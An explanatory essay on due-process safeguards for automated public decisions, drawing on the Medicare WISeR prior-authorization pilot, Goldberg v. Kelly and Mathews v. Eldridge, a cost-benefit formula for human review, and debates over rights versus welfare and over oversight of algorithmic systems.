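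Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished, and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Automatic approval should have prevented delays, but in March Ohio doctors complained of going weeks without an answer. Innovaccer (2026) later told the state's doctors that it had logged 45,000 cases since May and was approving about 80%, so most patients were waiting for requests that would be approved. The company was also receiving 80 to 100 calls, voicemails and emails each weekday, 70% of them from people who only wanted to know what had happened to a request.

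CMS pays the companies in a way that rewards refusals, so the savings alone don't show whether they cut waste or needed care. According to CMS, a company can earn money for each refusal that isn't overturned on resubmission or appeal, based on what Medicare usually spends on the service. EFF found that low quality scores reduce these payments by only 5–10%. Suppose a company receives 100 requests and refuses 30 when it should refuse 20. If none of the refusals are overturned, it earns 35% more than a careful company would, even after the full 10% penalty. If half of the ten wrongful refusals are overturned, it still earns 12.5% more. Nobody has shown that the companies behave this way.

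### *Goldberg* and *Mathews*

American courts have long had to decide when a safeguard is worth its cost. Before the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City had several checks on stopping welfare payments. A caseworker had to discuss any doubts about eligibility with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree to stop the payments. The recipient then had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file, and could send a written statement. If that official also agreed, the payments stopped at once. The recipient could ask for a full hearing afterwards and, if successful, would receive the withheld money.

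The recipients who sued wanted to speak in person and question witnesses while they still had an income, and the court agreed they were entitled to. It reasoned that stopping the money too early "may deprive an eligible recipient of the very means by which to live". People in that position are also less able to fight the agency, because they must concentrate on getting through the day. The recipient needed notice of the reasons, a chance to present evidence orally, and an impartial decision-maker who would explain the result, though the hearing did not have to resemble a trial.

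Justice Hugo Black dissented, partly because he expected delays for new applicants. He predicted that if agencies could not easily stop payments, they would investigate applicants exhaustively before paying them anything, leaving needy people destitute in the meantime.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned George Eldridge, whose disability benefits ended after officials concluded from medical reports that he had recovered. Under the procedure, a recipient filled in a questionnaire, could see a summary of the evidence and could reply in writing. A hearing came only after the payments had stopped. The U.S. Supreme Court found this sufficient, and set out three factors for such cases:

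- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of a further safeguard
- the government's interest, including the money and work that the safeguard would require

Eldridge's case came out differently from *Goldberg* mainly because disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so a recipient might have savings, a working spouse or another pension. The court also expected a hearing to add less, since doctors' written reports settle many disability cases, whereas a welfare dispute may depend on whether a witness is believable. The Social Security Administration summarises the ruling as finding that the burdens of a prior hearing would outweigh its benefits.

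Claimants who went as far as a hearing won 58.6% of the time. To gauge error, the court preferred to count those wins as a share of all denials, which gave 3.3%. Neither figure measures how often denials were wrong, and the success rates of Medicare appeals don't measure it either.

Justice William Brennan's dissent said that after the Eldridges' payments stopped, a lender foreclosed on their home, their furniture was repossessed, and the parents and children slept in one bed. The majority had judged the procedure by its results in most cases, which is a reasonable way to design a procedure for a very large programme but can still ruin individual people.

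### When does a review pay for itself?

An agency can turn the three *Mathews* factors into a rough calculation. As before, *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong and *d* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches. *H* is the harm of an uncorrected error, *k* the cost of reviewing one case, *t* the days of delay that the review adds, and *w* the cost of one day's delay to the person waiting. Reviewing a case is worthwhile when

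*e* × *d* × *H* > *k* + *t* × *w*.

The figures in this example are invented but plausible. An agency reviews 10,000 decisions, of which 3% are wrong, and its reviewers catch half of the errors. Each review costs the agency €40 and takes five days, and each day's wait costs the person affected €4. In total, the agency spends €400,000 and the people waiting lose €200,000. The reviewers correct 150 errors, so the combined cost is €4,000 per correction. Review is worth this cost only if a wrong decision does more than €4,000 of harm.

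The table shows how that threshold moves. A day's delay costs €4 in every row.

| What the agency does | Errors among cases checked | Share caught | Cost per case | Delay | Pays if an error does more harm than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews every case | 3% | 50% | €40 | 5 days | €4,000 |
| Reviews only flagged cases | 18% | 50% | €40 | 5 days | about €667 |
| Reviews every case, with a long queue | 3% | 50% | €40 | 20 days | €8,000 |
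| Reviews every case, with inattentive staff | 3% | 25% | €40 | 5 days | €8,000 |
| Texts each person to confirm the figures | 3% | 30% | €2 | 2 days | about €1,111 |

Selecting cases has by far the largest effect, if the agency can find a group in which 18% of decisions are wrong. The text message also does well because it is cheap and quick, even though it catches fewer errors than a reviewer would.

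The software itself may make reviewers less attentive. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes experiments in which tools that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance. When such a tool later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors. An agency that measures *d* only in the first month could therefore keep paying for a review that is no longer worthwhile.

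Managers cannot look up *H*, but the threshold means they only have to decide whether a wrongful refusal does more than €4,000 of harm, not estimate the exact amount. The harm probably exceeds €4,000 when refusing a housing benefit may lead to an eviction, but it almost never does for a parking permit.

The agency pays for the review (*k*), while the people affected bear the harm (*H*) and usually the delay. A manager who considers only the agency's budget will review nothing, and one who counts the harm but ignores the delay will set the threshold at €2,667 and review too much. If the agency keeps paying an existing benefit during the review, most of the cost of delay moves to the public budget, and waiting also allows new evidence to arrive.

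### What the calculation leaves out

The formula ignores reviewers who wrongly override correct decisions, which can be enough to make a worthwhile review harmful.

It also treats each error as separate, although one software fault can cause many. Suppose 100 of the 300 errors in each month's 10,000 decisions come from one fault in how the software reads joint accounts, and each error does €2,000 of harm. Reviewing every case would cost more than the harm it prevented. But reviewing a random 400 cases would cost only €24,000, including the cost of delay, and would have about an 87% chance of catching at least one error caused by the fault. Fixing the fault would prevent €200,000 of harm every month, provided the reviewer reports it as well as correcting the file.

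The average cost of a wrong refusal can be low even when some claimants lose far more than others. For example, a wrong refusal might cost nine claimants in ten €1,000, because they can borrow from family, and the tenth €21,000, because that person loses a home. The average is €3,000, which is below the threshold, so the agency reviews nobody. Reviewing only the claimants at risk of eviction would cost €60 per case and have an expected benefit of €315. However, the agency would have to identify them, and asking about rent arrears is an intrusion, though a fairly mild one.

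Errors can also affect some groups more than others. A system that is wrong in 2% of cases overall may be wrong in 15% of cases involving people with foreign documents. If that group is small, the overall error rate may look acceptable even though the group gets much worse treatment than everyone else.

Finally, the formula leaves out the value of being heard. Jerry Mashaw, an American administrative lawyer, argued in an article published the same year as *Mathews* that the court's test covered accuracy and cost but neglected dignity and equality. An economist could add a sum for dignity to the left-hand side, but any figure would be a guess, and some people would object to putting a price on dignity at all.

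### Weigh, limit or redesign

That disagreement about dignity leads to different views of how to settle the whole conflict.

Those who would weigh everything argue that a safeguard uses money even when nobody puts a price on it. The €400,000 that an agency spends on reviews could instead pay 444 people €900 each. In *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002), the Harvard law professors Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that the state should judge its rules only by their effects on people's well-being. They say that giving a principle of fairness weight apart from those effects can sometimes leave everyone worse off. They count dignity as part of people's well-being where people care about it. On this view, a safeguard that prevents little harm and delays thousands of payments is a mistake, even if its purpose is good.

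An agency that weighs costs against harms knows its staff costs precisely but can only guess at the harm to people who never complain. It is therefore likely to favour whatever is easy to measure, unless someone outside the agency estimates that harm.

Others hold that some rights limit what the state may do to save money. The lower court in *Goldberg* took this view of hearings, writing that additional expense "does not justify denying a hearing meeting the ordinary standards of due process". The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, meaning that an individual's right defeats a policy even when violating the right would make people better off overall. On this view, the state owes a claimant a fair hearing as it would owe a creditor a debt, and it cannot refuse the hearing because the money would do more good elsewhere.

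Most defenders of limits accept that cost sometimes matters. The same lower court left room for "overwhelming considerations", and the Supreme Court weighed the recipient's interest against the state's before ruling for the recipient. In a 1981 essay, Dworkin accepted that no society could afford the most accurate procedures. He argued that people are entitled to procedures that give proper weight to the special harm of injustice, and that apply the same weight to everyone. This claim is more modest than the slogan about trumps suggests. Under it, a city could skip hearings over parking permits, but could not skip them only for people on welfare on the grounds that they seldom sue.

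Black's dissent remains a serious objection to limits that protect only people who already receive a benefit. A rule against stopping payments without a hearing does not help an applicant in a six-month queue, and may make the queue longer. A limit on waiting times, like the new American deadlines, would protect applicants too.

The remaining answer is to redesign the system so that the principles and efficiency conflict less. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. They point to aviation, where the chance of a fatal accident per departure fell from 1 in 25,000 in 1959 to about 1 in 29 million as safety rules became stricter. They also favour regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test a system under a regulator's supervision and avoid fines if they follow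 the agreed plan. Spatola recommends that agencies "design for judgment", for example by testing whether staff can still detect failures after months of using a tool.

Aviation is a more favorable case than AI in government. Aircraft technology improved enormously over the same decades, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes, which scare passengers away. A benefits office loses no customers when it wrongly refuses a claim. EU legislators also acted as though rules impose burdens when they postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027.

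Redesign reduces the conflict in some cases. The American disability model shortened waits without putting anyone's benefit at risk, and the text message in the table achieves a good deal for €2. It makes sense to look for such changes before debating the philosophical questions, but they will not remove every conflict. An agency with a fixed budget eventually runs out of cheap improvements and has to decide whether to spend the next €40 on a review or on something else.

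One workable approach is to set a few limits first, such as no loss of subsistence income without a chance to be heard, and then weigh trade-offs within them. That weighing can determine which cases get a second review or how large an audit sample should be. People who want to weigh everything can accept the limits as rules of thumb that protect against biased estimates. Keeping the list short is difficult, but if every safeguard becomes a limit, applicants have to wait for all of them.

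### When the principles conflict with each other

Some of the hardest choices concern equal treatment rather than money. Human oversight gives officials discretion to take account of unusual circumstances, but that discretion also leads to unequal treatment. Just Security's *Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI* warns that people may treat similar cases differently, while machines may miss relevant differences between cases. The article predicts that machines will eventually allocate many benefits better than people. It argues that courts should then relax the old rule against officials committing in advance to how they will use their discretion, and instead examine how an agency bought and tested its system.

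A strict program and human caseworkers can make about the same number of mistakes. If 100 people miss a deadline, 20 of them because they were in hospital, a strict program refuses all 100, including the 20 it should have excused. Caseworkers might excuse 15 of the 20 but also 16 of the other 80, which makes 21 mistakes. They wrongly refuse fewer ill people than the program does, but their mistakes are less predictable because they depend on who opens the file. A written exception for anyone with proof of a hospital stay would prevent most of the mistakes in both cases. Caseworkers would still be needed to judge reasons that nobody has written down yet, and each good reason they accept could become a new written exception.

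Explaining a decision can conflict with someone else's privacy. A tenant whose file contains a stranger's wages needs to know about the mistake, but a full explanation would reveal who the stranger is and where they work. The agency can usually satisfy both people by telling her that the wages belong to someone with the same surname and a different date of birth. The conflict is harder to settle when a fraud investigation began with a tip from a neighbour, because the claimant may be unable to answer the accusation without working out who made it.

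Public approval can get in the way of quick correction. In the WISeR pilot, CMS was demanding changes from its contractors within weeks of the launch. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS should have sent Congress the document launching the pilot before it took effect. A House committee voted in June to cut off the pilot's funding, but the bill stalled, and in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. Hanson reports that the pilot was still running in November under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December. CMS acted much faster, but it was correcting contractors it had chosen, under a payment scheme it had designed, and only an outside body is likely to question those choices.

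A local council that must approve every change to a system would delay repairs as well as launches. The council could let the agency make urgent repairs immediately, provided the agency reports them within days and the repairs lapse after three months unless the council votes to keep them. Any change that gives the system more power would still need approval first.

It is not always clear whether a change to a model is a repair. When Amsterdam's developers corrected their fraud model's bias by nationality, the model became less fair to full-time parents. No engineer should make that choice between groups alone, even when time is short. The agency could instead stop using the model for the affected files the same day and have staff decide them until the council has voted on the new version.
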